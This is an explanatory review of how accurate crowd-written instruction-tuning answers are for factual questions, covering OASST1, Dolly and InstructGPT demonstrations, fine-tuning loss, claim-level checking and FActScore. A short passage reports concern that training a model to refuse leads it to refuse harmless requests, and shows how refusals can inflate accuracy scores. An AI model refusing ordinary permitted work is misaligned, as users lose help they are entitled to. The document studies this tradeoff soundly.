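# Quality of crowd-sourced instruction-tuning data for factual questions

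## What crowd-written instruction data is and how a factual answer in it can fail

Instruction-tuning data is a collection of prompts, each paired with an answer, that developers use to train a language model to act as an assistant. Crowd-written data is written by hand by many people, who may be volunteers, company employees or paid workers. The prompts cover most of what people ask of an assistant, and many are factual questions. A factual answer can fail because it is false, or because it states something true that the model being trained could not have produced by itself. Several research groups believe that training on the second kind of answer teaches models to make things up.

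OpenAssistant Conversations (OASST1), a volunteer-written dataset released in 2023, includes the prompt "Do you have any information about the Commodore 64?", which asks about a home computer from 1982. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives this prompt as an example of an instruction that calls for a factual reply.

### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given the Commodore question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual remedy, which Ouyang and colleagues set out in 2022. First, people write demonstrations of good answers, and developers train the model to reproduce them. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the answer that the model learns to reproduce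 is the target answer. People then rank several of the model's outputs, and developers train a separate reward model to predict those rankings. Finally, developers use the reward model's scores to train the language model further with reinforcement learning.

Write *x* for the prompt and *y*₁ to *y*_T for the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the target answer. SFT adjusts the model's parameters θ to make this quantity small:

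$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

At each position, the model receives the prompt and the earlier words of the target answer, and it assigns a probability to the word the writer used next. SFT raises that probability. If the writer put "August" and the model gives it a probability of 0.5, the loss at that word is 0.69; at a probability of 0.01, it is 4.61. The loss doesn't depend on whether the answer is true, so if the writer had put "January", SFT would raise the probability of "January" in the same way.

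The formula also has no term for what the model is unsure of. Training rewards an admission of ignorance only where the writer admitted ignorance. Because the probabilities of all possible openings add up to one, training on an answer that begins "Of course" makes every other opening less likely, including refusals. The loss is highest on words the model could not have predicted, which in a factual answer are often the names, dates and figures.

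*DONKII* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2023) tests whether perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, can detect bad training examples. The 20 tasks with the highest perplexity in one large dataset included empty answers, truncated prompts and answers with severe factual or spelling errors. But a rare true fact can also raise perplexity, so high perplexity alone doesn't show that an answer is false.

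### Where instruction data comes from

Weber-Genzel and colleagues sort instruction data by origin. People make converted datasets by writing templates that turn each item in an existing academic collection into a prompt and an answer. The answers are short, averaging nine words in Public Pool of Prompts and six in Super-Natural Instructions, the two converted collections they examined.

To make model-written data, people give a language model a few examples and ask it for new ones. The Alpaca dataset contains 52,000 pairs made this way with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model. Answers in the version that Weber-Genzel and colleagues examined average 44 words.

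In crowd-written instruction data, people write the answers. Besides OASST1, the best-known open example is databricks-dolly-15k (Dolly), which employees of the software company Databricks wrote in 2023. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote OASST1 in 35 languages, playing either the person asking or the assistant. It contains 161,443 messages, but fewer are usable for factual training, since 52,159 of its 66,497 conversation trees consist of one opening prompt and no reply. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) counts 22,079 distinct English prompts in OASST1, against 81,673 in Self-Instruct, a model-written set. Experiments use even less of OASST1. Lin and colleagues took 3,200 English opening prompts, each with its top-ranked human answer, and their own model classified 1,013 of them as needing facts. In *Stick to What You Know* (2026), Becker, Kemmler and colleagues used 3,468 opening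 exchanges, a set they call small compared with current training mixtures.

For factual questions, it matters whether a person or a model wrote the answer, because they can draw on different sources. A model writing from memory can include only what it can generate, correct or not, while a volunteer can look things up. Kilcher and colleagues report that people in the assistant role often did so, under rules that largely let them decide how much to check. Looking things up should make answers more accurate, but it also brings in facts that the base model may never have learned. Lin and colleagues raise this concern about human answers in general.

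These datasets can also mix human and machine writing. OASST1 includes 8,576 synthetic messages, and Kilcher and colleagues concede that some contributors may have used automated tools to enter text. Other datasets pair human prompts with machine replies.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Lin and colleagues also print a short reply to the Commodore prompt. After "Of course" it describes the machine as an 8-bit home computer that Commodore International released in August 1982. For checking purposes that sentence holds four claims:

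- The Commodore 64 is a home computer.
- It is an 8-bit machine.
- Commodore International released it.
- The release took place in August 1982.

"Of course" contains no claims. When an answer is split into claims, a wrong month makes one claim false without affecting the other three. Lin and colleagues measured the benefit of splitting when they built an automatic fact-checker. They ranked answers by the number of errors it found and compared the ranking with one based on human annotation. The rank correlation was 0.34 when the checker worked claim by claim and 0.25 when it worked sentence by sentence. Even 0.34 is modest agreement, so small differences between automatic factuality scores may not be reliable.

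Most target answers are much longer than the Commodore reply. Becker and colleagues split 3,467 OASST1 answers into 64,301 claims, an average of 18.5 per answer. They classed 62% of the claims as dependent on knowledge; the rest were matters of context, opinion or general reasoning. Their count includes knowledge that an answer uses without stating it, such as the syllable pattern of a haiku. An automatic splitter may also return a claim that nobody can check on its own, such as "He has appeared in numerous films", because it doesn't identify "he".

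Each claim then needs evidence, and the evidence is a little inconsistent even for a simple machine. HomeComputerMuseum's *Commodore 64* dates the first showing to January 1982 and the release to August, which supports the August claim. University of Victoria Libraries' *Commodore 64* opens with the January introduction and mentions August only as the start of marketing, so a hasty checker could reject the claim based on that page. Sales claims are harder to check because Middle Georgia State University's *Commodore 64* gives around 17 million units, while the University of Victoria Libraries page gives independent estimates of 10 to 17 million.

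Some claims also become outdated. The launch price of $595 is fixed, but its modern equivalent is $1,545 on the Victoria page (in 2018 dollars) and about $2,000 on the museum's page (in 2025 dollars). Weber-Genzel and colleagues count such time-dependent answers among the factual faults of instruction data. A claim is supported if a particular body of evidence confirms it, so a supported claim is usually true but can still be false.

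### True or false, known or unknown

A claim is known to the base model if the model can reliably produce it when asked, and unknown otherwise. A known claim can be false, because a model can reliably repeat a mistake.

The table describes a hypothetical base model that has learned the general description of the Commodore 64, has not reliably learned its components, and confuses the January showing with the release. Nobody has run this test on an actual model, and the entries only illustrate the four combinations.

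| | Known to the base model | Unknown to the base model |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "It is an 8-bit home computer." May teach the model to present what it already has as an answer. | "Its processor is a MOS Technology 6510." May teach the fact, or a habit of supplying details it cannot recall. |
| **False** | "It was released in January 1982." May reinforce the mistake and teach the model to state it as an assistant would. | "Its name refers to a 64-bit processor." May teach the falsehood, or the same habit of supplying details. |

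The loss function explains why the columns differ. If the model has already learned a claim, it gives the words a high probability, so training mostly changes the answer's tone, its length, and how readily the model replies at all. If the claim is new to the model, the loss is high on the words that state the fact. Training can lower that loss by storing the fact or by making the model more likely to supply a plausible processor name wherever one belongs, even for machines it has learned nothing about. Becker and colleagues regard SFT as a poor way to store facts because models need to meet a new fact in a lot of text before they learn it reliably, and SFT is small compared with the training before it. This makes it plausible that the model learns to guess, but the loss function alone does not determine whether it does that or stores the fact.

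OASST1 contains claims that are true but unknown. One volunteer wrote that dark matter makes up approximately 85% of the matter in the known universe. Becker and colleagues put five questions about this to Qwen 3 4B, a small base model from Alibaba, and sampled two answers to each. All ten gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy, not its share of matter. In another case, a volunteer correctly traced a lyric to the Beatles' "Dear Prudence", but all ten of the model's answers named "Beautiful Day" by U2. A claim can also be false but known. If the dark matter claim had said 27%, the target answer would have been wrong but would have matched all ten of the model's answers.

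No single check can therefore catch both problems. A fact-checker would remove the January release and the 64-bit processor but keep the MOS 6510. A test of the model's knowledge would remove both processor claims but miss the January release.

### Known to which model, and how well

A true claim can be known to one base model and unknown to another, so the same dataset may suit one model and exceed what another knows. Becker and colleagues tested the 39,853 knowledge-dependent claims in their OASST1 answers on two base models. They classified 79.4% as known to Qwen 3 4B and 80.7% as known to OLMo 3 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. That left 8,199 claims unknown to Qwen and 7,685 unknown to OLMo, so at least 514 claims were classified differently for the two models. The gap is small, and some of it may be noise from sampling the answers. The two models are also close in size and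 generation, so a comparison with a much weaker or much stronger model would better test how much the known share can vary.

About 80% of the claims were known to Qwen, but with eighteen claims in an answer, the unknown ones affect many answers. Becker and colleagues rewrote the answers to remove claims unknown to Qwen. Of the 3,165 that were still answers afterwards, only 1,127 had contained no unknown claims before the rewrite.

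These figures are inferred from models' behaviour, because nobody can directly list the facts a model holds. Researchers typically ask about a claim in several wordings and count how often the replies agree with it, so the wording affects the result. For example, one OASST1 answer states that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Qwen gave the year in nine of ten replies but named the wrong city in three, and Becker and colleagues' procedure classified the claim as unknown. It classified a nearly identical claim as known, because the questions about that claim happened to mention Kraków as the earlier capital.

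Labeling each claim as either known or unknown hides partial knowledge, as when a model gets the year right nine times and the city right seven times. Becker and colleagues list this two-way division as a limitation of their work. With the same model and data, the share of claims counted as known ranged from 53.6% to 84.7% depending on how strict the criteria were. Any report of the percentage of a dataset that is unknown to a model should therefore state the test and cut-off used.

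### FActScore and what happens to refusals

To measure how training has affected a model's factual accuracy, researchers ask it for long answers, often short biographies, and check each claim. They usually summarize the results with FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. It is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports, averaged over all answers.

Suppose a model receives three prompts. Its reply about the Commodore 64 contains four claims and gets the month wrong, so 75% of its claims are supported. Its biography of a minor actor contains ten claims, of which five, or 50%, are supported. It answers the third prompt by saying that it does not know. This refusal contains no claims, so its share of supported claims is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. One convention leaves refusals out of the average. Another counts a refusal as fully supported because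 it contains no false claims. The lower row of the table shows the results if the model also declines to write the biography.

| Replies | Refusals left out | Refusals count as fully supported | Supported claims given to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers, one refusal | 62.5% | 75.0% | 8 |
| One answer, two refusals | 75.0% | 91.7% | 3 |

Both scores rise when the model drops the biography, although the user loses five true claims along with five unsupported ones. A model that refuses everything scores 100% under one convention and has no score under the other.

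How refusals are counted matters just as much in real evaluations. Becker and colleagues asked Qwen 3 Instruct, Alibaba's finished assistant, for 500 biographies, and it refused 243 times. They report an average FActScore of 79.3, counting refusals as fully supported. Excluding refusals lowers that average to about 60. They also report that 60.5% of all claims in the answers it did give were supported. The two lower figures show how far to trust the assistant when it answers, while the 79.3 also reflects its caution.

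The original FActScore lowers the scores of answers with fewer than ten claims to discourage thin replies, so the four-claim Commodore answer would lose points even if every claim were correct. Lin and colleagues omit this penalty and report the average numbers of correct and false claims beside the score. Becker and colleagues exclude any claim that the retrieved evidence neither confirms nor refutes. Because these choices can change a score, FActScores from different studies are a poor basis for ranking models. Comparisons are safest between models that one group has scored in the same way, with refusals and supported claims counted alongside the scores.

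## How the answers were written and checked

The rules for writing and reviewing answers are early evidence of a dataset's likely accuracy. People wrote the answers in OASST1, in Dolly and in the demonstrations OpenAI collected for InstructGPT, its instruction-following models of 2022, but under very different rules. The volunteers behind OASST1 were supposed to verify their facts. Databricks employees wrote Dolly partly from Wikipedia passages and partly from general knowledge. OpenAI had its contractors put helpfulness above truthfulness.

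### OASST1, from prompt to release

The OASST1 volunteers used a website that divided each conversation into separate tasks. One person could write a question, another could answer it, and several more could judge the answer. Volunteers chose a type of task or let the site pick one at random, weighted toward the types it needed most. Kilcher and colleagues count more than 625,000 completed tasks.

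Each conversation began with a prompt, and the project encouraged the kind of questions people would ask a search engine or a specialist. Other volunteers reviewed the prompt, and a lottery then decided which prompts would receive replies. Writing prompts was so popular that most were still in the lottery when the project released the data.

Next, a volunteer replied as the assistant. The guidelines for this task included the instruction "Present only information that has been verified by credible sources". Writers also had to warn the user about anything unverified, and on high-risk topics such as medicine or law they had to add that a language model can be wrong. They did not have to cite their sources. Kilcher and colleagues describe labels, timestamps, languages and ranks attached to the messages, but no field for a source, so anyone who wants to know where a volunteer found a date has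 to research it again.

One rule barred writers from supplying information "inaccessible to the assistant, such as the current weather". This covers live information, which no trained model could have, but not obscure encyclopedia facts that a particular base model never learned.

The guidelines called for concise replies, but a progress bar under the website's text box encouraged longer ones. Longer factual answers usually contain more claims that need checking.

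Reviewers then labelled the reply. The project's published settings, which changed during collection, required three reviews per reply. Reviewers were supposed to research whether the reply was accurate, skip it if they could not tell, and put factual accuracy and helpfulness "first and foremost" when scoring quality.

The released labels include quality, creativity, humour, helpfulness, violence and rudeness, but not accuracy. Reviewers' quality scores combined accuracy, helpfulness and compliance with the other guidelines, so a low score could mean a false date or a badly formatted paragraph. Reviewers also answered a yes-or-no question about whether the reply was bad, which covered both incorrect information and failure to address the request.

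The 461,292 quality ratings may overstate how much checking took place. They average 2.9 for each of the 161,443 messages. More than half of those messages are prompts or follow-up questions, which make few factual claims, and many ratings may concern traits such as politeness.

When a message had two or more replies, volunteers ranked them. Accuracy and helpfulness again came first, but rankers also had to penalise missing warnings, poor formatting and superfluous detail. They had to rank replies that admitted to not knowing the answer below correct replies and above incorrect ones. This order is sensible for factual questions because it places a wrong guess below an admission of ignorance.

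Still, writers had little reason to answer that the assistant did not know. The guidelines discouraged dodging questions, and a volunteer who did not know the answer could skip the task. If more than 25 people skipped a message, the site automatically halted the conversation. Skipping helped keep guesses out of the dataset, but the hardest questions could also drop out without leaving an example of an assistant saying that it does not know.

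The project merged the individual rankings with a voting method called ranked pairs. Suppose two volunteers rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. All three prefer A to C and B to C, so the method fixes those preferences first. It then places A above B, by two votes to one, which gives the final order A, B, C. A would come first even if it were a well-written mistake and B were correct. The ranking screen let volunteers mark all the replies to a message as factually incorrect, but Kilcher and colleagues do not include that mark among the released labels. A top rank therefore means that volunteers preferred a reply to the others, which may all have been wrong. This affects later research that trained on top-ranked answers, such as the work of Lin and colleagues.

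Writers earned more points for a reply than for a prompt, and they received a large part of the points only after other users had judged their work. They could lose points if others voted a reply down. A board called the Trollboard listed the users with the most negative labels and reports so that moderators could check those users first. Moderators could delete a single message or everything a user had written.

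The project released several versions of the data, including one with the messages it had filtered out as spam. For instruction tuning, Kilcher and colleagues recommend the 10,968 completed conversation trees, which contain 92,365 messages. LAION, the non-profit group that hosted the project's code, later published a final version called oasst2, but Lin and colleagues used OASST1, as did Becker and colleagues.

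### Dolly, from a passage or from general knowledge

Databricks collected Dolly in March and April 2023 to create instruction data that companies could use commercially. OpenAI's terms barred developers from using ChatGPT output to train competing models, and many open datasets contained such output. Databricks therefore invited its roughly 5,000 employees to write prompts and answers in eight categories. At least at first, the same person usually wrote both a prompt and its answer.

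For closed question answering, Databricks employees copied a passage from Wikipedia, wrote a question about it and gave a factually correct answer based on the passage. In one record, the question is when Virgin Australia started operating, and the answer, 31 August 2000, matches the passage. Each record includes the passage, so readers can quickly check the answer against it. Databricks warns on its dataset card that errors in Wikipedia may carry over into the data, and it gave employees no guidance on which passages to choose.

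Closed questions also avoid much of the problem of unknown facts if developers keep the passage in the training prompt. The model can then learn to find "31 August 2000" in the passage instead of recalling the date.

Open question answering covered opinions as well as facts, and came without a passage. Employees were to write questions that a person could answer from general knowledge "or at most a single search". But they were separately told to avoid information from any website except Wikipedia, and to use Wikipedia only in certain categories. It is unclear from these rules whether someone answering an open question could look anything up.

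One open question in Dolly asks who became king of Holland in 1806. The answer given is William I of the Netherlands, but the correct answer is Louis Bonaparte, Napoleon's brother. A single search would have caught the mistake, and nothing in the record would alert a later reader to it. A false answer could therefore pass through the whole procedure, though one example doesn't show how common such errors are.

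Halfway through the project, Databricks also let employees answer questions that colleagues had written. Employees had to choose only questions they could reasonably expect to answer correctly, and rephrase them. As in OASST1, a person who did not know the answer could move on to another question. The instructions on the card contain no rule about writing "I don't know".

Databricks kept the instructions "succinct by design" so that more people would finish the task, and acknowledges in the dataset card that this may have made compliance less rigorous. The card adds "Caveat emptor" ("buyer beware"). The documentation for the model trained on Dolly states more directly that the data may contain typos and factual errors.

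The card describes no review step, but there was some informal editing. According to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), chief executive Ali Ghodsi described incentives for employees to submit examples and improve their colleagues' examples.

Databricks offered those incentives through a contest. Qiita's *Free Dolly* (2023), a Japanese translation of the company's launch announcement, describes prizes for the top 20 contributors and a leaderboard updated each night. The company had doubted that it would reach 10,000 results, but it collected more than 15,000 in a week. If the leaderboard counted submissions, as the concern about volume suggests, an employee who spent time checking an answer would fall behind one who used that time to write more. OASST1's points created a similar incentive, but at least part of the reward depended on what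 other users thought of the answer.

### InstructGPT, with helpfulness first

Both projects drew on OpenAI's earlier work. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors OpenAI hired through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers and ranked model outputs. The supervised training set contained about 13,000 prompts, some from the contractors and others from customers who had tried earlier models.

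OpenAI screened the contractors on four criteria. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own judgements. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7 with a cut-off of about 6, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. None of the criteria directly tested whether a candidate could research a factual question or notice a false statement, although accuracy may have influenced the rankings of overall quality.

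OpenAI changed the contractors' instructions over time. When labelling training data, contractors had to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI reversed this order for the final evaluation of the models. Ouyang and colleagues explain that truthfulness and harmlessness are what they "really care about", but that putting them first during training would have required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse. They also worried that a model trained to refuse would start refusing harmless requests.

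The published excerpt of the instructions comes from the evaluation stage. Under these instructions, a truthful answer contains no clearly false information and corrects any false premise in the question. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should reject the premise, and "It's not totally clear" is not good enough. This standard is useful for factual questions, but contractors used it to judge finished models. For the demonstrations, helpfulness came first, so a writer who was unsure of a fact had reason to attempt an answer.

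Ouyang and colleagues describe training sessions for the contractors, detailed instructions and a shared chat room for questions, but no separate fact-check of the finished demonstrations. They trained GPT-3, the base model, on the demonstrations for 16 passes, so any false date in them appeared in training 16 times.

The table compares the procedures as their organisers described them.

| Answers | Who wrote them | Were sources required? | Who checked them? | Was "I don't know" acceptable? |
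|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1 | Volunteers | Writers had to verify facts but not cite sources | Other volunteers, with moderators for reported messages | Yes; rankers placed it above a wrong answer and below a correct one |
| Dolly, closed questions | Databricks employees | Yes, a Wikipedia passage in the record | No formal review described; colleagues could edit | No stated rule; the answer had to come from the passage |
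| Dolly, open questions | Databricks employees | No | No formal review described; colleagues could edit | No stated rule; employees could choose other questions |
| InstructGPT demonstrations | About 40 paid contractors | No stated requirement | No separate fact-check described | No stated rule; helpfulness came before truthfulness |

### Time, expertise and pasted chatbot text

OASST1 had the most demanding rules, and following them would have taken a lot of time. The OASST1 answers that Becker and colleagues examined average 11.5 claims that depend on knowledge. At one minute per claim, the writer and each of three reviewers would need more than eleven minutes to check an average answer. The writers and reviewers were unpaid volunteers. Kilcher and colleagues don't report how long the writers' research took or how many claims it covered.

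Dolly's tasks were meant to be quick. For summaries, Databricks asked employees to avoid anything that would take more than three to five minutes. The company set up the contest because employees also had their normal jobs to do. For InstructGPT, the only published indication of pace is a screenshot of the rating screen with a timer at 5 minutes 39 seconds. It shows one rating task, not how long contractors spent writing an answer.

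The writers' expertise also varied. Ghodsi told Tech Brew that Dolly's writers included very few doctors or musicians. Since the employees mostly chose their own questions, these gaps in expertise may have limited the range of topics more than they reduced accuracy. The InstructGPT contractors had less control over what they answered, because many of their prompts came from customers. They could skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, but Ouyang and colleagues don't mention whether they could skip questions outside their knowledge. Of the 19 contractors who answered a voluntary survey, 17 had an undergraduate or master's degree and none had a doctorate.

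In OASST1, anyone could answer a question meant for a specialist. The annotators were 89.1% male, with a median age of 26, and a small number of very active users wrote a significant share of the data. If one of those users checked facts carelessly, many answers would be affected. Reviewers could catch some of these mistakes, but they came from the same community and might have had the same gaps in knowledge.

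ChatGPT was already in wide use when volunteers wrote OASST1, and copying from it was an easy way to earn points. The guidelines prohibited this, and the project banned users it caught and deleted their contributions. It also searched for telltale phrases such as "as a large language model" and removed the messages that contained them. Users could evade this search by deleting the sentence with the telltale phrase.

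Databricks also told employees not to use generative AI, and it had a legal reason to want them to comply. Its dataset card doesn't describe any method of detecting violations. Pasted chatbot answers would complicate research on both datasets, because they may contain invented facts that a volunteer with a reference book would have avoided. They may also be easier for another model to reproduce, since at least one model has already generated them. A researcher comparing human answers with machine answers could then underestimate how much they differ.

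### Crowd-written answers in a training mixture

Developers rarely train on one of these datasets alone. In 2023, Kilcher and colleagues trained a version of Falcon-40B, an open base model, on a mixture of 88,407 examples and published its composition. Almost exactly half the examples came from OASST1 (29,899) and Dolly (14,250). The rest included chatbot conversations, programming exercises and school mathematics.

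This mixture combined answers written under incompatible rules. OASST1 volunteers were supposed to verify each fact, Dolly employees could answer from memory, and the chatbot conversations had machine-written replies. SFT trains the model to reproduce all three kinds of answer. The settings also appear to include the two highest-ranked OASST1 replies to each message, in which case the ranking would have excluded neither reply when a message had only two.

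Half is a large share by later standards, given how small OASST1 is compared with current mixtures. A set that small can still be useful for experiments because researchers can inspect every answer and change one property at a time.

### Tests of the procedures

Organisers can describe their safeguards and incentives in detail without knowing how many answers are correct. Some tested their procedures, but mostly measured things other than accuracy.

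Kilcher and colleagues tested moderation with Detoxify, a program that scores text for toxicity. The average score was 4.6% for the 3,422 deleted messages and 1.0% for the 71,359 that remained, so moderators removed the more offensive material. The scores of the deleted messages were still low, and the researchers suggest that factual mistakes or poor grammar may explain some deletions. They didn't count how many messages moderators removed for either reason.

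In a survey of 270 contributors, about 59% agreed that the messages they saw while rating or ranking were of really high quality, and 11% disagreed. These results may be too favorable because the respondents came from the project's own chat server, where the most committed volunteers were likely to be. The survey also measured general impressions, and a reader can be impressed by an answer that contains a wrong date.

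Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time about which outputs they preferred. High agreement suggests that they understood the task in a similar way, but people who share a misconception will also agree about which outputs they prefer.

On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, the finished InstructGPT models added made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Putting helpfulness first during labelling therefore did not prevent an improvement on this measure. However, the models had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so the improvement can't be credited to the demonstrations alone. The measure also tests faithfulness to a supplied text more than knowledge of the world.

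Databricks made the strongest claim with the least support. In its launch announcement, quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Open Source Language Model Named Dolly 2.0 Trained Similarly To ChatGPT*, the company contrasts its professionally written, "high quality" data with synthetic datasets that often contain hallucinations and factual errors. As evidence, it says the trained model behaves well, but a model can follow instructions well even when some of the answers it was trained on include false statements.

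Benchmark scores have the same weakness. Kilcher and colleagues write that models trained on OASST1 consistently outperform their base models. After training on top-ranked conversations, Falcon-40B rose from 72.29 to 74.04 on an average of seven language-understanding tests, but Pythia-12B, a smaller open model, slipped from 60.33 to 60.28. These tests cover reading comprehension, common sense and school science, and a model could gain two points on them whether or not the volunteers' answers were true.

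## What inspections of the answers found

Nobody appears to have published a claim-by-claim accuracy audit of OASST1, Dolly or No Robots, a human-written instruction dataset from the company Hugging Face. Researchers have inspected related data, including conversations that paid workers wrote from Wikipedia passages, academic collections converted into instructions, and answers from language models. Most of these inspections did not measure how often human answers are false, so their percentages are easy to misread.

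### Conversations written from a passage

In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) found hallucinations in more than 60% of the replies in three crowd-written dialogue datasets, the highest figure for human-written replies. Their definition of hallucination covered more than false claims stated as fact.

The datasets were meant to train chatbots to answer from a supplied text. In Wizard of Wikipedia, one worker plays an apprentice who wants to learn about a topic, and the other plays a wizard who receives a passage from Wikipedia and writes the replies. CMU-DoG contains conversations about films, and Topical-Chat covers more subjects, with material from Reddit, Wikipedia and news articles.

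Two students with a background in linguistics read 200 randomly chosen replies from each dataset alongside the passage the writer had seen. They marked whether the passage supported all, part or none of each reply. They had separate labels for generic replies such as "Sounds good" and for replies that matched the passage but did not fit the conversation.

In Wizard of Wikipedia, 42.3% of replies mixed supported and unsupported content and 19.7% were wholly unsupported. In total, 62.0% contained unsupported content, compared with 66.5% in CMU-DoG and 63.9% in Topical-Chat. The students who rated the replies agreed closely, with Fleiss' kappa between 0.83 and 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

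Dziri and colleagues then had four workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judge 4,000 more replies from Wizard of Wikipedia. The workers, who had passed a 14-question test and a supervised pilot round, found unsupported content in 74.4% of the replies. The researchers treat this as confirmation of the smaller study, and both results do show that unsupported content is common. But the 12-point gap between them is too large for the size of the smaller sample to explain, so the two groups probably used different standards for what counts as unsupported.

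### Unsupported is not the same as false

Judges counted a reply as a hallucination if they could not derive it from the passage, even if it was true. One passage described time-travel stories in which characters change history. The wizard replied that their favourite version of time travel was in *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*. The passage doesn't mention Harry Potter, so the reply counted as a hallucination, although a statement of taste is not a factual error.

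Dziri and colleagues classed 50.9% of the hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia as disclosure, meaning opinions, feelings and personal experience. The share was 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in Topical-Chat. The rest included irrelevant questions, agreement with something the passage didn't support, and extra facts. Excluding disclosures lowers the share of Wizard of Wikipedia replies with hallucinations from 62.0% to roughly 30%. Some of the remaining replies contain extra facts, but nobody checked whether those facts were true, so the study gives no rate of false statements.

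The passages in Wizard of Wikipedia were also short, averaging 27 words, so a true reply could include facts they left out. If a passage about the Commodore 64 gives only its maker and release month, a wizard who correctly adds that it is an 8-bit machine is counted as hallucinating. A reply that repeats an error in the passage, such as the wrong release month, counts as fully supported. The number of unsupported replies can therefore be higher or lower than the number of false ones.

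The study is still useful evidence about how people write when given a source. Dziri and colleagues suggest that workers had little incentive to stick to the passage and sometimes relied on their own knowledge or invented a persona. Some tasks also invited opinion. CMU-DoG workers, for example, could be asked to persuade the other person to watch a film. OASST1 volunteers had different instructions and no supplied passage, so there is no reason to expect the same percentages.

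### What models learned from these conversations

Dziri and colleagues also trained three models on each dataset, and the same two students judged 200 replies from each. The models were GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019; DoHA, which has an extra mechanism for reading the supplied document; and CTRL, a version of GPT-2 with control codes that steer it towards objective, supported replies. The table gives the share of replies with unsupported content.

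| Dataset | Human replies | GPT-2 | DoHA | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0% | 81.2% | 68.5% | 36.0% |
| CMU-DoG | 66.5% | 81.5% | 72.5% | 67.0% |
| Topical-Chat | 63.9% | 79.0% | 78.0% | 65.2% |

In eight of the nine cases, the model's rate was higher than the human rate. Dziri and colleagues call this amplification, but the evidence for it is uneven. With 200 replies on each side, gaps of six or seven points could easily be chance, and CTRL's two increases are about one point or less. GPT-2's increases on all three datasets and DoHA's increase on Topical-Chat are 14 points or more, which makes them much less likely to be chance.

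CTRL did much better on Wizard of Wikipedia, but 42.0% of its replies there matched the passage without fitting the conversation, compared with 8.5% of the human replies. Most of these CTRL replies copied large parts or all of the passage.

The researchers suggest several reasons for the amplification, including the random sampling of words during generation and patterns learned in earlier training on internet text. Their experiment can't separate these causes from the effect of the human replies, because it had no comparison models trained on corrected dialogue. The models were also given the passage each time, so the results only concern whether a model stays with a source. An assistant answering from memory could behave differently.

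### Errors in converted and model-written instructions

Weber-Genzel and colleagues looked for errors in instruction data itself. They sorted what they found into six categories:

- incorrect output, such as an empty answer or a "yes" where the label should be "no"
- factual knowledge and mathematics
- noise, such as leftover technical text
- underspecified input, where the prompt lacks something needed for the task
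- tasks that a text-only model cannot do, such as identifying a bird in a picture
- broken formatting

False answers also appear outside the category for facts. In one example from Super-Natural Instructions, a passage explains that twins can have different fathers, and the prompt asks whether this is possible, but the target answer is "No". Weber-Genzel and colleagues class this as a flipped label, but a model trained on it still learns to give a false answer. They left hallucination out of their taxonomy because they thought it needed separate work.

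The method for finding errors was different for each dataset. For Super-Natural Instructions, it was to compare each task as its contributor first uploaded it with the peer-reviewed version. At least one answer had changed in 455 of 1,613 tasks. Three annotators then looked for tasks in which at least 90% of the changed answers had originally contained an error, and all three agreed on 17.

Researchers who inspected the Alpaca data started from a version that volunteers had corrected. They took 300 entries that were missing from that version and paired each with a similar entry from it. Three of the researchers judged the pairs without knowing which entry came from which version. All three agreed that 146 entries were clearly faulty. Of these, 77 were noise and 14 were errors of fact or arithmetic. One target answer, for example, gives the average of 10, 12 and 15 as 12.67 instead of 12.33.

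In the Public Pool of Prompts, the researchers fixed the errors they had noticed and then deliberately added new ones. They emptied some answers, shortened some prompts, swapped answers between prompts and replaced other answers with text from a language model. This let them control the errors, which is useful for testing a detection method.

These counts do not give an overall error rate. The 17 tasks came from a set that reviewers had already changed, and a task with only a few bad answers would not have qualified. Volunteers had also corrected or removed all 300 of the Alpaca entries. Another 48,425 Alpaca entries remained unlabelled, so the 14 factual errors could be a small or a large part of the total. In addition, none of the three datasets is crowd-written instruction data.

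Such errors are hard to see. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used discussion instead of majority voting because even their expert annotators sometimes missed crucial details and changed their minds. They also tested whether they could find bad answers by ranking all answers by the average probability a model gave their words. On Alpaca's factual errors, this ranking scored 55.7% for average precision, which measures how near the top of the list the errors appear, compared with 29.8% for a random order. The result is promising at best because there were only 14 errors.

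### Dolly's answers as an unchecked answer key

In *Factcheck-Bench*, Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023) used questions from Dolly to collect false statements by ChatGPT, so they checked ChatGPT's answers rather than those of the Databricks employees. They gave ChatGPT the questions without the Wikipedia passages and kept an answer as a likely mistake when it differed a lot in meaning from the employee's answer.

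This method treats the human answers as correct, although the researchers did not check them. For example, Dolly's human answer to the question about the king of Holland in 1806 is false, so a correct reply from ChatGPT would differ from it and could wrongly look suspicious.

Wang and colleagues next ran an automatic fact-checker and kept Dolly questions only if it supported less than 20% of the claims in ChatGPT's answer. They added ChatGPT failures from social media and their own experience. The final set had 94 answers, 55 of them to Dolly questions. Ten annotators worked in pairs, checking each claim separately and then settling their disagreements. Of the 661 claims worth checking, 159 were false and 30 remained unresolved even after a manual search.

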